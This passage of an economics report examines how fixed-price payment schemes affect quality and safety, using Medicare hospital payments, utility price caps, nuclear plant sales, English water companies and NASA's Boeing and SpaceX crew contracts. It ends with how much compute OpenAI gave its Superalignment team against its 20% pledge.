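Medicare cut all the weights by 1.22% in 1990 to correct errors in its own calculations. The cut took back more than hospitals had gained from the new upcoding, but hospitals that had kept honest records lost the same percentage. Across-the-board cuts like this protect the payer's budget but give honest hospitals another reason to start upcoding.

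Upcoding also makes the medical evidence harder to interpret. If hospitals record mild cases as severe ones, the death rate among "severe" cases will fall even if care has not improved. Healthcare Economist raises this as a reason for caution about Cutler's results. RAND's study is less affected because the team measured how sick patients were when they arrived.

### Avoiding costly patients

A hospital paid a fixed price can often predict which patients will lose it money. Two people with a broken hip may bring in the same payment even though one is otherwise healthy and the other is frail with several illnesses. Joseph Newhouse's 1989 research, which Dafny cites, found that patients in unprofitable diagnosis groups became more likely to end up in public hospitals after the payment change. Newhouse looked for signs that private hospitals were transferring such patients after admitting them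 and found none, so it isn't clear how the shift happened.

Private Medicare plans provide more detailed evidence. Medicare pays these insurers a fixed sum for each member, and the insurer must cover the member's care. A plan must accept any applicant in its area, but its advertising and extra benefits, such as gym memberships, can influence who applies.

Before 2004, Medicare's payments to health plans depended mainly on factors such as members' age, sex and county, which explained only about 1% of the variation in people's medical spending. Plans attracted healthier people and received too much for them. In 2004 Medicare introduced a new form of *risk adjustment*, which raises the payment for members with any of about 70 medical conditions. The new formula explained about 11% of the variation. Insurers can probably predict at least 20 to 25%, so they could still hope to pick out people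 whose care would cost less than the formula predicted.

*How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?* (Brown, Duggan and colleagues, 2014) uses a small example to show why this could leave the government no better off. Equal numbers of people are healthy, have cancer in remission, or are receiving chemotherapy, and they cost the plan 5, 6 and 13 each. Before risk adjustment, the plan receives the overall average cost of 8 for everyone. Afterwards it receives 5 for a healthy person and 9.5, the average of 6 and 13, for anyone in either cancer group. Attracting a particular type through advertising or benefits costs 1 for healthy people and 2 for either cancer group.

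| Type of member | Cost of care | Cost of attracting them | Profit before | Profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Cancer in remission | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Receiving chemotherapy | 13 | 2 | −7 | −5.5 |

Before risk adjustment, the plan seeks out healthy people, and the government pays 8 for care that costs 5. Afterwards, the plan seeks out people in remission from cancer, and the government pays 9.5 for care that costs 6. The overpayment rises from 3 to 3.5, while the plan's profit falls because finding these members costs more. The result depends on how much costs vary among sick people. If the two cancer groups cost 7 and 12 instead, risk adjustment lowers the overpayment from 3 to 2.5.

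Brown and colleagues then followed people in a national survey from 1994 to 2006, including more than 1,500 moves from traditional Medicare to a private plan. Before 2004, the people who moved had much lower risk scores (the formula's prediction of their costs) than those who stayed. About a third of that gap disappeared after risk adjustment began, so plans were no longer avoiding people with the listed conditions as much as before. But the new members' costs, relative to their risk scores, were over $1,200 a year lower than those of earlier movers. The total difference in spending between those who moved and those who stayed hardly changed.

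They found no evidence that overpayments fell, and estimated a rise equal to about 9% of average Medicare spending per person. Members' satisfaction and quality of care improved little or not at all. People with the highest risk scores remained unprofitable because the formula still predicted too little spending for them. Risk adjustment also created a new opportunity for upcoding. Officials found that private plans recorded illnesses more fully than doctors in traditional Medicare did, for example by writing "diabetes with complications" where a doctor might write "diabetes".

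Later evidence is mixed. Brown and colleagues cite an official analysis of 2007 and 2008 that found nearly the same amount of selection, and another study that found less. By then Medicare was paying plans considerably more than the expected cost of an average member, which gave them less reason to be selective. Paying every plan generously reduces selection, but it is expensive.

### Joint replacement

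The best-designed test of a fixed payment in health care has had fairly good results. In April 2016 Medicare began a programme for hip and knee replacements that set a target price for the period from admission until 90 days after discharge. If total spending was below the target, a hospital that met a minimum quality score could receive the difference as a bonus, up to a limit.

Officials randomly assigned 75 metropolitan areas to the programme and 121 to a control group, and later exempted eight of the 75. Hospitals in the participating areas could not refuse. Earlier studies of such *bundled payments* had found large savings, but mostly among a few hospitals that had volunteered, perhaps because they expected to do well. In *Mandatory Medicare Bundled Payment Program for Lower Extremity Joint Replacement*, Finkelstein, Ji and colleagues (2018) analysed 131,285 operations at 1,633 hospitals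 in the programme's first year.

In the control areas, 33.7% of patients went from hospital to a nursing home or similar institution. The share was 2.9 percentage points lower under the bundled payment, and spending on such institutions was $307 lower per operation, from a base of $3,871. Total spending was $453 lower, or about 2%, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. Complications, emergency visits and readmissions did not differ significantly, nor did the number of patients hospitals treated or how sick they were.

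The incentive was weak that year. Hospitals could earn a bonus of up to 5% of the target price but faced no penalty for overspending. Both limits were due to reach 20% by the fifth year. The quality score was also based almost entirely on data from before the programme began. Over the first 18 months, spending per operation fell by about 3% relative to the control areas, before bonuses and penalties. Complications did not rise, and hospitals did not turn away higher-risk patients.

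The 90-day period probably helped. Under the 1983 system, a hospital could save money by sending a patient to a nursing home early, because someone else paid for the nursing home. Under the bundled payment, the bills for nursing homes and readmissions counted against the hospital's target, so hospitals had a reason to ask whether a patient needed a nursing home at all. Joint replacement is also a relatively easy case for a fixed price, since it is usually planned and hospitals do it often.

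Medicare extended the approach in January 2026 with the Transforming Episode Accountability Model, which is mandatory for hospitals in selected areas and covers five kinds of surgery, including joint replacement and heart bypass. It counts spending for only 30 days after the patient leaves hospital, so hospitals bear less of the cost of later problems. The first year isn't over, so there are no full-year results to compare with those of the earlier programme.

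### Why hospitals are a favourable case

There is strong evidence that hospitals cut costs, and good evidence that they shifted risk to nursing homes, families, other insurers and Medicare itself. It is harder to establish that they gave too little care, because none of these studies measured how much care would have been best. Hospitals probably gave too much care under full reimbursement, so giving less could have been an improvement. The unstable patients and the earlier deaths suggest that some cuts went too far, but the death rates suggest that most did not do serious harm.

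Harm is also unusually easy to detect in hospitals. Nearly 30% of the patients in RAND's sample died within 180 days, so a large deterioration would have been obvious in a few thousand records. An increase in rare accidents is much harder to detect. Suppose a fixed price doubled the rate of serious accidents from 1 to 2 per 1,000 jobs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need more than 23,000 jobs from before the change and as many from after it. Few buyers of safety work will ever have that many comparable jobs.

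The large number of similar patients also helps Medicare set a reasonable price, because Medicare can use the average cost at other hospitals. Having many patients also protects the hospital from bad luck. If the cost of a single case typically differs from the price by 50%, the average cost of 100 independent cases will typically differ by only about 5%. A contractor with one unusual project lacks this protection and may have to cut something if the project goes badly.

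Finally, treatment decisions rest mostly with doctors and nurses who have strong professional standards, and many work for non-profit hospitals. Outside reviewers regularly audit the recorded diagnoses, and the government can prosecute fraud and reward employees who report it. Upcoding grew anyway, especially at for-profit hospitals, which suggests that professional standards protected patients better than they protected the payer. But the last patients in RAND's study entered hospital in 1986, only about three years after the change. That is probably too early to test Ellis and McGuire's worry that hospitals would gradually favour doctors who care more about profit.

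## Did reliability and safety suffer under price caps?

Water and electricity companies have worked under fixed prices for decades, long enough for slow damage to appear. Power cuts became less common in Britain and American nuclear plants had fewer mishaps, but English water companies now have serious problems with sewage spills and ageing pipes.

### How a price cap works

A company that owns the only pipes or power lines in an area could charge almost anything, so a regulator limits its prices. The older method, *cost-of-service regulation*, sets prices that cover the company's actual costs plus a return on its investment. Under a *price cap*, the regulator sets the price several years ahead and the company keeps what it saves. Joskow (2008), in *Incentive Regulation and Its Application to Electricity Networks*, gives the usual formula:

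next year's price = this year's price × (1 + inflation − x)

Here x is the yearly productivity gain that the regulator expects. If inflation is 3% and x is 2%, the price can rise by 1%. The company's own costs don't appear in the formula, so the reimbursement share is zero while the cap lasts.

A price cap with regular reviews can reward a company more for delaying work than for becoming more efficient. Caps usually last about five years, after which the regulator reviews the company's costs and sets a new starting price. Suppose a company finds a way to save 10 a year permanently, and the regulator passes the whole saving on to customers at the next review. With future money discounted at 5% a year, the company keeps only about 22% of what the saving is worth. If it instead puts off replacing a pipe that customers are already paying for, and the regulator includes the same pipe in the next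 price, the company keeps the entire cost of the pipe.

Companies are especially tempted to delay maintenance because most equipment keeps working for years after a missed overhaul. They can book the saving in this year's accounts, and any failure that results may come after the next review.

### Power cuts

Britain put its regional electricity companies under price caps when it privatised them in 1990. Joskow reports that their customers afterwards had fewer interruptions and lost fewer minutes of supply. He thinks this was probably because the regulator combined the caps with quality standards, backed by penalties and rewards.

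The early caps were also generous. On average they let prices rise 2.5% a year faster than inflation, so the companies had little need to cut anything. Joskow cites research by Domah and Pollitt, which found that the companies' controllable costs rose at first and fell sharply only after 1995. He warns that the effects of the caps are hard to separate from those of privatisation and restructuring.

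There was waste to cut. The operator of the English and Welsh transmission grid at first passed the cost of balancing supply and demand straight on to its customers. That cost rose from about $75 million in 1990/91 to almost $400 million in 1993/94. In 1994 the regulator began rewarding the operator for savings, and by 1999/2000 the cost had fallen to about $25 million.

Quality rules seem to have helped elsewhere too. *Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services* covers 143 distributors in Latin America and the Caribbean between 2003 and 2019. After regulators introduced quality rules, the average customer's time without power fell by 40% and the number of interruptions by 45%. Other improvements may account for part of this, although the rules also had a significant effect in the statistical estimates. Private distributors did better on average, but the worst performers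 were also private.

Reliability fared worse in Ontario, where it declined after ten years of incentive regulation, according to *Ontario's Failed Experiment (Part 1)* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2009).

Without penalties, a distributor has little reason to prevent power cuts, because they barely affect its sales. If the average customer loses 80 minutes of supply a year, the distributor loses only about 0.015% of its annual revenue, even if it earns nothing during those minutes. Halving the interruptions would bring in almost no extra money, so a distributor under a cap could easily decide that the repairs weren't worth making.

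### Nuclear plants that lost cost-based prices

When US states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s and early 2000s, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies. The new owners sold power at market prices instead of prices based on their costs. This went further than a price cap, since no regulator would later adjust the price to match a plant's costs. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety.

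Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this with a *difference-in-differences* comparison. This method subtracts the change at the unsold reactors from the change at the sold ones over the same period, which removes any industry-wide trend. The hospital studies mostly lacked such a comparison group.

In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) lists the measures of safety: unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the safety regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. All of them fell at the sold plants relative to the unsold ones. The estimates are imprecise because such events are uncommon, but they don't indicate that safety got worse. The sold plants were also running more, which would normally create more opportunities for something to go wrong. Earlier research by Davis and Wolfram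 found that the sales raised generation by 10 percentage points.

Hausman's explanation is that safe plants make more money. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so it earns a large margin every hour it runs. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earned $20 per megawatt-hour above its running costs, a one-month shutdown would cost its owner about $14 million, not counting repairs. That gives the owner good reason to spend money on maintenance that prevents shutdowns. The regulated utilities had less to lose from a shutdown because their prices followed their costs.

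However, this explanation depends on a safety regulator that can close a dangerous plant. Hausman stresses that the results might not hold under weaker regulation. They also might not hold at a plant about to close for good, whose owner has few future profits to protect.

The study also can't measure the risk of a catastrophe, because such accidents are too rare to compare between the two groups of reactors. Hausman assumes that fires and malfunctions tend to rise and fall with the risk of catastrophe. That is reasonable, but an owner could reduce the faults that interrupt production while neglecting equipment that matters only in an emergency.

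### Water in England and Wales

The water regulator, Ofwat, has set price limits every five years since the industry was privatised in 1989. The government asked the Independent Water Commission, led by Jon Cunliffe, to review the whole system. Its *Final Report* (2025) concluded that Ofwat had relied too heavily on statistical comparisons between companies and had not watched closely enough how they built and maintained their infrastructure or managed their finances.

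Ofwat bases its allowance for running and maintaining the network mainly on companies' past spending. If a company needs to spend 100 a year on maintenance but spends only 80, it has a backlog of 100 after five years, but 80 a year looks like enough from its accounts. Ofwat will not find the problem by comparing companies if the others have also underspent. In its 2024 review, Ofwat began to include some forecasts of future maintenance needs.

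The allowances for renewing pipes were low. According to the National Infrastructure Commission's *Letter to Ofwat on asset management* (2023), the 2019 price review funded companies based on plans to renew 0.4% of their water mains a year. At that rate, replacing the whole network would take 250 years. Reckon's *Embedding Forward Looking Asset Risk Management in the Regulatory Framework* (2025), written for the water companies' trade body, argues that Ofwat's modelling paid for even less renewal than Ofwat claimed. The companies have an interest in larger allowances, though, and Ofwat told Parliament that in 2019 it did not reject any scheme because of the effect on bills.

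Ofwat had earlier evidence that maintenance might need more money. In 2008 it made companies revalue all their assets, and the results implied much higher costs for wear and tear. Ofwat adjusted the figures for some companies, but it wasn't satisfied with the evidence for a general increase, which would have raised bills considerably. It has not ordered a full revaluation since.

Companies could also lose money by asking for more. Thames Water had the least healthy assets in the industry by Ofwat's measures, and in the 2024 review it requested a larger maintenance allowance. Ofwat judged the company's evidence insufficient and its plan inadequate, and reduced its allowed return by an amount worth £141 million.

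In the 2026 announcement *Water companies face new obligations to prove their infrastructure is fit*, an Ofwat director said that poor maintenance can go unnoticed for years until something fails, and pointed to recent water outages in Tunbridge Wells. Ofwat now proposes to make companies prove that they have a sound system for managing their assets. The announcement also gives some evidence that better maintenance can reduce failures quickly. Affinity Water raised the share of its maintenance that was planned from 84% to 94%, and after it began to monitor the condition of its large pumps, their failure rate fell from 1.11% to 0.5% in two years.

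### Debt, dividends and weak enforcement

Price caps are only one possible cause of these problems. English water companies also borrowed heavily and paid dividends while their infrastructure aged, and regulators rarely inspected their work.

The debt was partly a response to the price rules. Ofwat allows each company a return based on an assumed mix of debt and shareholders' money. If it assumes half of each, and debt costs 4% and shareholders' money 8%, the allowance is 6%. A company that raises 80% of its money through debt at the same rates has an average cost of 4.8% and keeps the difference. In practice, lenders and shareholders ask for higher returns as debt rises, but the Commission accepted that Ofwat's method may have encouraged borrowing. Interest payments leave a company less able to afford an unexpected repair.

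Underinvestment is harder to blame on dividends alone, because it also occurred at Scottish Water, which is publicly owned and pays no dividends to private shareholders. When Scotland began to base maintenance funding on the full cost of replacing Scottish Water's assets, it found that planned investment had met only 40% of the need. Scotland's regulator compares the company's costs with those of English companies, so low English spending could have influenced Scottish spending. Even so, the Scottish case suggests that pressure to keep bills down can lead to neglect without private shareholders.

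In England, weak enforcement gave companies more freedom to cut spending. The regulators did not routinely inspect projects or track them in detail, and until recently the government had encouraged Ofwat to reduce its oversight. Witnesses told the Commission that companies could therefore underspend and keep some of the money. Companies could also move money from maintenance to dividends, or to new assets that would earn a return. In 2024 Ofwat began to take back money for certain projects that companies fail to deliver, but this rule covers only about 38% of total spending, and most of that is for improvements rather than maintenance.

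The same companies supply drinking water under the same price limits, with the same owners and debts. The Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Reforming the water sector* (2026) calls drinking water one of the few parts of the system that work relatively well, but criticises the companies for sewage overflows, pollution and interruptions to supply. Drinking water has a specialist inspectorate and scientific standards for tap water. Evidently, a price cap doesn't damage every kind of quality equally, even when combined with heavy debt.

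The government seems to agree that oversight was the larger problem. Mondaq's *Water Sector Reforms* summarizes the government's January 2026 plans, which keep the five-year price reviews but replace Ofwat with a single new regulator that will also take over the water work of three other bodies. According to The Independent's *Water companies to undergo ‘MOTs’*, this regulator will have a chief engineer, a post that has been missing for two decades, and companies will have to check their equipment before it fails.

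### When a failure stops the income

The clearest difference between the nuclear plants and the water companies is that a reactor has nothing to sell while it is shut down, whereas a water company still collects its bills after its sewage works pollutes a river. This is because its customers can't switch supplier and many of the people who use the river aren't its customers. Since 2015 Ofwat has limited each company's total revenue rather than its price per unit, which further weakens the link between income and service. British electricity distributors also lose little revenue directly from a power cut, but the regulator's penalties partly made up for that.

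Ofwat has also used penalties. It greatly expanded its rewards and fines for performance after 2014, and in the first four years of the 2019 price period these cost four companies their entire allowed return to shareholders. Such penalties can work badly when the damage is old, because a company may need decades to renew its pipes and a fine for this year's leaks leaves it with less money for the work. The loss of income has to come early enough to affect the decision to skip maintenance.

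Some dangerous faults don't interrupt production. A reactor can keep generating power with a broken backup pump, and its owner may lose nothing unless the main pump also fails. Such a fault stops the owner's income before an accident only if an inspector finds it and orders the plant to shut down.

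## Who pays when the fixed sum proves too small or too large?

A contractor with a single project may discover halfway through that finishing the work will cost more than the money it has left. Unlike a water company that overspends, it can't ask for a larger allowance at the next price review.

### Four responses to a shortfall

Suppose a contractor agrees to do a job for 100. After spending 70, it finds that finishing will take another 60, so the job will cost 130 and the contractor will be 30 short.

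The contractor can absorb the loss of 30, which then falls on its owners. It can cut work that the payer doesn't see, such as 30 worth of testing. It then breaks even, and the people who would be hurt by a failure bear the extra risk, usually without knowing it. It can renegotiate, and the payer bears whatever part of the 30 it agrees to cover. Or it can walk away, which leaves the payer with an unfinished job, a delay and a search for a replacement. A provider with many small jobs may be able to avoid the expensive ones in advance, as hospitals sometimes could with patients, but a contractor with one large project can't.

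Whether the contractor abandons the job depends partly on when it gets paid. If it receives the full 100 on completion, it will spend the remaining 60 to collect 100, even though it loses 30 overall. If it has already received 70 in stages, finishing means spending 60 to collect 30, so it does better to leave unless the penalties and the damage to its reputation would together cost it more than 30.

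NASA, the US space agency, lost a spacesuit supplier under a fixed-price contract. It chose Axiom Space and Collins Aerospace in 2022. The contract allowed payment for a milestone only after the supplier completed it, but in December 2023 NASA approved partial payments to both companies, according to Ex Terra's *NASA OIG*. Collins finished its preliminary design for a space station suit a year late, in June 2024. NASA and Collins agreed to remove the company's orders that year, according to *Fiscal Year 2026 Audit Reports* from the agency's auditor, the Office of Inspector General (OIG). NASA had paid each company $5 million in 2023 to start work on the other's type of suit, which limited the delay when Collins left.

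### NASA's two crew contracts

Boeing's contract to carry astronauts involved much larger losses. After retiring the Space Shuttle in 2011, NASA depended on Russian spacecraft to reach the International Space Station. In 2014 it awarded fixed-price contracts to the American companies Boeing, for $4.2 billion, and SpaceX, for $2.6 billion, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. Each company would develop its own spacecraft and then sell NASA six flights.

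NASA certified SpaceX's Crew Dragon in 2020, and the spacecraft had completed 12 crewed missions by June 2026. NASA has still not certified Boeing's Starliner. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that Boeing has absorbed most of Starliner's extra costs, which passed $2 billion in 2025. Those costs are nearly half of the original price, and the contract protected NASA from most of them.

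Fixed prices didn't protect NASA completely. NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019) found that NASA had agreed to pay Boeing $287.2 million above its fixed prices for four missions. Boeing had asked for more than the contract specified, and NASA wanted to avoid a gap in flights and keep Boeing in the programme. The auditors considered $187 million of this unnecessary. They also noted that NASA gave SpaceX no chance to propose a solution, although SpaceX had previously offered to build spacecraft faster.

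Starliner first carried astronauts on June 5, 2024, on a test flight that was supposed to last 8 to 14 days. As it approached the space station, five thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward to dock. Controllers and crew recovered four, and it docked. NASA later brought Starliner home empty, and reports that the two astronauts returned on a SpaceX spacecraft in March 2025. Another thruster failed during Starliner's descent. If the one remaining backup had failed too, anyone on board would have died, according to the investigation report quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them*.

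An independent team spent most of 2025 investigating for NASA, which released the team's report in February 2026 and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. As The Space Review summarises it, the report identifies three root causes:

- NASA took a hands-off approach when the programme began, and so never had enough knowledge of the spacecraft to accept it as a service.
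- Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate during design, so the thrusters operated outside the conditions for which Boeing had qualified them.
- NASA's crew programme wanted two successful providers so much that it accepted greater risk.

This list does not include the fixed price. The first cause comes closest, because NASA chose to buy a service instead of supervising a vehicle's design. Zimmerman's *NASA on Starliner* quotes a passage of the report stating that NASA's teams were prohibited from giving feedback during key design phases. According to SpaceQ (2026), the capsule had too little backup for the engine burns that bring it out of orbit, a design flaw that had existed since early development but that nobody identified until shortly before the 2024 flight.

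A payer that reimburses costs has to examine the contractor's records to check the bills. A payer with a fixed price can still inspect the work closely, but it can more easily leave the contractor alone. NASA had only limited rights to Boeing's flight simulator data and, according to NASA OIG, didn't use those rights.

The investigators' published findings don't show that Boeing dropped tests to save money. Its losses might still have led it to skimp, and the thruster problem is compatible with that. Tests before the first uncrewed flight in 2019 had already suggested that the thrusters could get hotter than they were qualified for, and thrusters failed on both uncrewed flights, yet neither Boeing nor NASA resolved the cause. The investigators attribute the gaps in testing to poor engineering and weak supervision of subcontractors, and they also blame NASA for agreeing to fly with the problem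 unresolved.

SpaceX worked under the same type of contract as Boeing, for a smaller sum, and succeeded. In 2019, though, NASA OIG found that both companies had safety problems with parachutes, propulsion and launch abort systems, and that both were at least two years late. Crew Dragon's later record is strong evidence against the claim that a fixed price by itself makes a spacecraft unsafe. The older arrangement, in which the government owned its vehicles and controlled the work, also did not prevent the loss of the shuttles Challenger and Columbia with their crews.

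Still, two companies are a very small sample. SpaceX had been flying cargo to the station since 2012. It also carries private astronauts, so a reliable capsule is worth more to it than NASA's payments alone. NASA's auditors concluded that Boeing's long experience had made the agency overconfident, so NASA may also have supervised the two companies differently.

NASA paid for some of the consequences, as the problems on the 2024 flight cost the government about $200 million, according to SpacePolicyOnline. Under NASA's revised contract with Boeing, the next flight will carry only cargo, and three crewed flights will follow instead of six, with options for two more. The contract's value has fallen to $3.7 billion while SpaceX's has grown to $4.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing Starliner costly but cheaper for NASA than SpaceX switch, audit says*. No astronauts will fly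 on Starliner until 2028, because Boeing still has safety redesigns to complete (Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026)).

### When the recipient expects a rescue

Boeing's extra $287.2 million was small compared with its losses, but some recipients can expect the payer to cover most of an overrun, even under a nominally fixed-price contract. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this a *soft budget constraint*. He had observed that socialist governments repeatedly rescued loss-making state firms through subsidies, tax relief and easy credit, and that the firms' managers therefore had little reason to control costs.

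An expected rescue works like a hidden reimbursement share. Suppose a provider is sure to exceed its budget and thinks there is a 50% chance that the payer will cover the whole overrun. Each extra dollar then costs the provider 50 cents on average, as it would with a reimbursement share of a = 0.5. In the worked model, its cost-cutting effort falls from 10 to 5, but its safety spending rises from 9 to 36, so a soft budget isn't necessarily bad for safety. This increase in safety spending depends on the payer being as willing to cover overruns from safety work as any others. The payer also ends up with a reimbursement share it didn't choose.

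When a fixed sum proves too small, the payer will find it difficult to refuse more money, for reasons Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) explain in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*. Suppose a payer funds a project that it expects to cost 100 and be worth 120. After it has spent the 100, the project turns out to need another 60, and an unfinished project is worth nothing. The payer can't recover the first 100, so it compares the remaining cost of 60 with the value of 120 and pays. It loses 40 overall, but it would have lost 100 by stopping.

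A recipient who knows from the start that a job will cost 160 can predict that the payer will help with the shortfall. It therefore has a reason to propose the job at 100, because the payer would reject it at 160. The payer can threaten not to help, but the recipient won't believe the threat if carrying it out would leave the payer worse off than giving in.

In Dewatripont and Maskin's model of lending, many small lenders discipline borrowers more than one large lender does. A small lender can't afford to fund a project's second stage alone and has to bring in another lender, who will take much of the return. The first lender then has less reason to monitor the project and make it succeed, so a rescue is less likely to be worthwhile and the borrower can't count on one.

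A payer can also make its threat more believable by having another supplier ready, but military buyers often have none. Wang and San Miguel (2011), in *Unintended Consequences of Advocating Use of Fixed-Price Contracts in Defense Acquisition Practice*, cite figures showing that single-source contracts rose from 76% of spending on major US weapons programmes in 2004 to 87% in 2008. If only one company can build a weapon, the government can't drop that company without giving up or delaying the weapon.

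NASA hired two companies so that it would have a backup. Once SpaceX was flying, NASA could have threatened to drop Boeing with little risk of losing access to the station, but the threat was less believable because NASA wanted to keep two providers. According to The Spokesman-Review, the June 2026 audit found that keeping Starliner would be cheaper than relying on SpaceX alone, so NASA may still have a financial reason to continue with it.

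A payer can relax its requirements to rescue a project without spending any money. In 2019 NASA OIG reported that NASA was letting both companies defer or change planned demonstrations on uncrewed test flights to save time, and warned that this might raise the risk of a serious failure. NASA later accepted the thruster risk on Starliner's crewed flight. The investigators' third root cause has the same logic as a soft budget constraint, though they don't describe it as one. A payer who badly wants a supplier to succeed will make concessions. If the price is truly fixed, the concessions are more likely to be made on safety, and the payer may hardly notice making them.

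### When the harm exceeds the recipient's assets

Many recipients, unlike Boeing, couldn't survive a loss of $2 billion. Once a company is bankrupt, the remaining costs fall on the payer and the company's other creditors. NASA also buys deliveries to the Moon at fixed prices, partly from small and fairly new companies. By June 2024, costs across these missions had risen by $208.2 million, the average delivery was at least 14 months late, and the fixed prices had put the companies under financial pressure (Ex Terra's *Auditors Flag Cost Overruns, Safety Gaps in NASA's Moon Lander Programs*).

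Bankruptcy also limits what a company can lose by hurting people. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a company takes too little care when the harm it could cause exceeds its assets, because any larger accident costs it only what it owns.

Suppose a firm has assets of $20 million and could cause an accident that does $1 billion of harm. The chance of the accident is 1%, and a test costing $2 million would reduce it to 0.5%. The test prevents an average of $5 million of harm, so the firm should run it. But the firm can never pay more than $20 million, so the test reduces its own expected payment by only $100,000. Even if courts always hold the firm fully liable, it saves an average of $1.9 million by skipping the test. The firm would need assets of $400 million before the test was worth the money to it.

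A negligence rule, under which the firm pays only if it skipped a test it should have run, works somewhat better because running the test removes the firm's whole liability instead of half of it. The expected saving is 1% of the firm's assets, so a firm with $200 million would run the test, but the firm with $20 million still wouldn't.

The same firm may also take on too many dangerous jobs, since other people bear most of the risk. It also has little reason to insure itself for the full $1 billion, because most of the premium would cover compensation it could never have been forced to pay.

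Under a fixed price, an overrun makes this problem worse. If the firm loses $15 million on a project, it has only $5 million left, and the test is then worth $25,000 to it instead of $100,000. The firm therefore has less reason to be careful just when it is looking for costs to cut. Managers may still run the test because they care about the potential victims or because an accident would end their careers, and a regulator can require it. But a payer that chooses the cheapest bidder should check whether that bidder could afford both an overrun and an accident.

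### When the sum is too large and the remainder lapses

The US government provides the best evidence of how recipients behave when they must spend an allowance by the end of the year or lose it.

Most federal agencies cannot make new commitments from their annual budgets after September 30. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) examined federal purchases from 2004 to 2009. Agencies committed 8.7% of the year's contract spending in the last week, 4.9 times the average for the other weeks.

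A year-end surge in spending isn't necessarily wasteful. Congress often passes budgets late, which delays good projects as well as bad ones, and an agency may sensibly wait until it knows what it can afford. So Liebman and Mahoney also looked at quality, using the government's published ratings of 686 large information technology projects worth about $130 billion. Projects that began in the last week of the fiscal year had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower rating, depending on the statistical method. The ratings rely partly on the agencies' own judgment, and they don't fully separate projects that were never worth much from good projects that officials arranged in a hurry, though the government got less for its money in either case.

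The Department of Justice can carry unspent money over for later technology purchases, so it offers a small comparison. Its technology spending rose only slightly at the end of the year. It started only one large project in the last week of a year, and that project was rated well above average.

Liebman and Mahoney attribute wasteful year-end spending to agencies saving for emergencies. An official who doesn't know what the agency will need later in the year prudently holds some money back. If nothing goes wrong, the official spends what is left in September on whatever is available, because the agency will soon be unable to use it. Year-end waste therefore doesn't prove that the budget was too large in July.

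If unspent money lapses, a safety team can't save across years. Suppose a team receives 100 a year, has 80 worth of good regular work, and faces an emergency costing 60 about once in five years. If it could keep what it didn't spend, two quiet years would leave it with 40, enough to cover the emergency when added to the third year's spare 20. If it can't, it never has more than 20 to spare. It will spend that 20 on minor projects in quiet years and be 40 short when the emergency comes.

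If unspent money lapses at the end of the year, the team will learn to keep a list of things it can buy quickly in the last month, which favours equipment over research that takes a year. Computing time lapses too, because unused chip-hours can't be stored, but a company can let a team exchange hours it doesn't need this month for later ones. Without such an arrangement, the team can deal with a large emergency only by dropping regular work or asking management for more. If management usually agrees, the team has a soft budget constraint despite the fixed sum.

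## How much compute do AI companies give to safety research, and do they keep their promises?

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to that amount.

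### Refused requests at OpenAI

OpenAI's managers review each team's compute every quarter. Between reviews, researchers can ask for extra, known as "flex" compute. About half a dozen sources told Fortune that senior managers routinely refused Superalignment's flex requests (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The team of about 25 people did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

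The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or shares, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. However, Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Five sources said the team's trouble getting compute became worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. But another said the team had been short of compute from the start. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to win the team its share of compute, and he took no part in its work after that November. If they are right, the team's compute depended more on who spoke for it at the quarterly review than on the public pledge.

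OpenAI later denied that it had promised the compute to this team. In a 2024 letter to US senators, it wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company and that it was still keeping it, but the letter gave no figure for the compute provided so far. The original announcement partly supports this reply, because OpenAI wrote there that it expected many teams to contribute. But it had dedicated the compute to the *alignment* of systems far more capable than people, which means making those systems behave as people intend. That is much narrower than safety work in general, which could include stopping today's chatbot from giving offensive answers.

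### What 20% could mean

OpenAI apparently never settled how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year.

These readings imply very different amounts of compute. Suppose OpenAI's chips in July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year, and its capacity then doubled annually. It would use 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth, or 1,500 in total.

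| Reading of the pledge | Owed in first year | Owed in fourth year | Owed over four years | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has each year | 20 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of July 2023 capacity, every year | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of July 2023 capacity, every year | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 1% of July 2023 capacity for three years, then 17% | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |

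The largest total is 15 times the smallest. The words "secured to date" rule out the 300, but someone who remembered only "20% of compute" would probably expect it. An amount based on 2023 capacity also quickly becomes a smaller share of a growing company's compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, up from a smaller share of a smaller total a year earlier.

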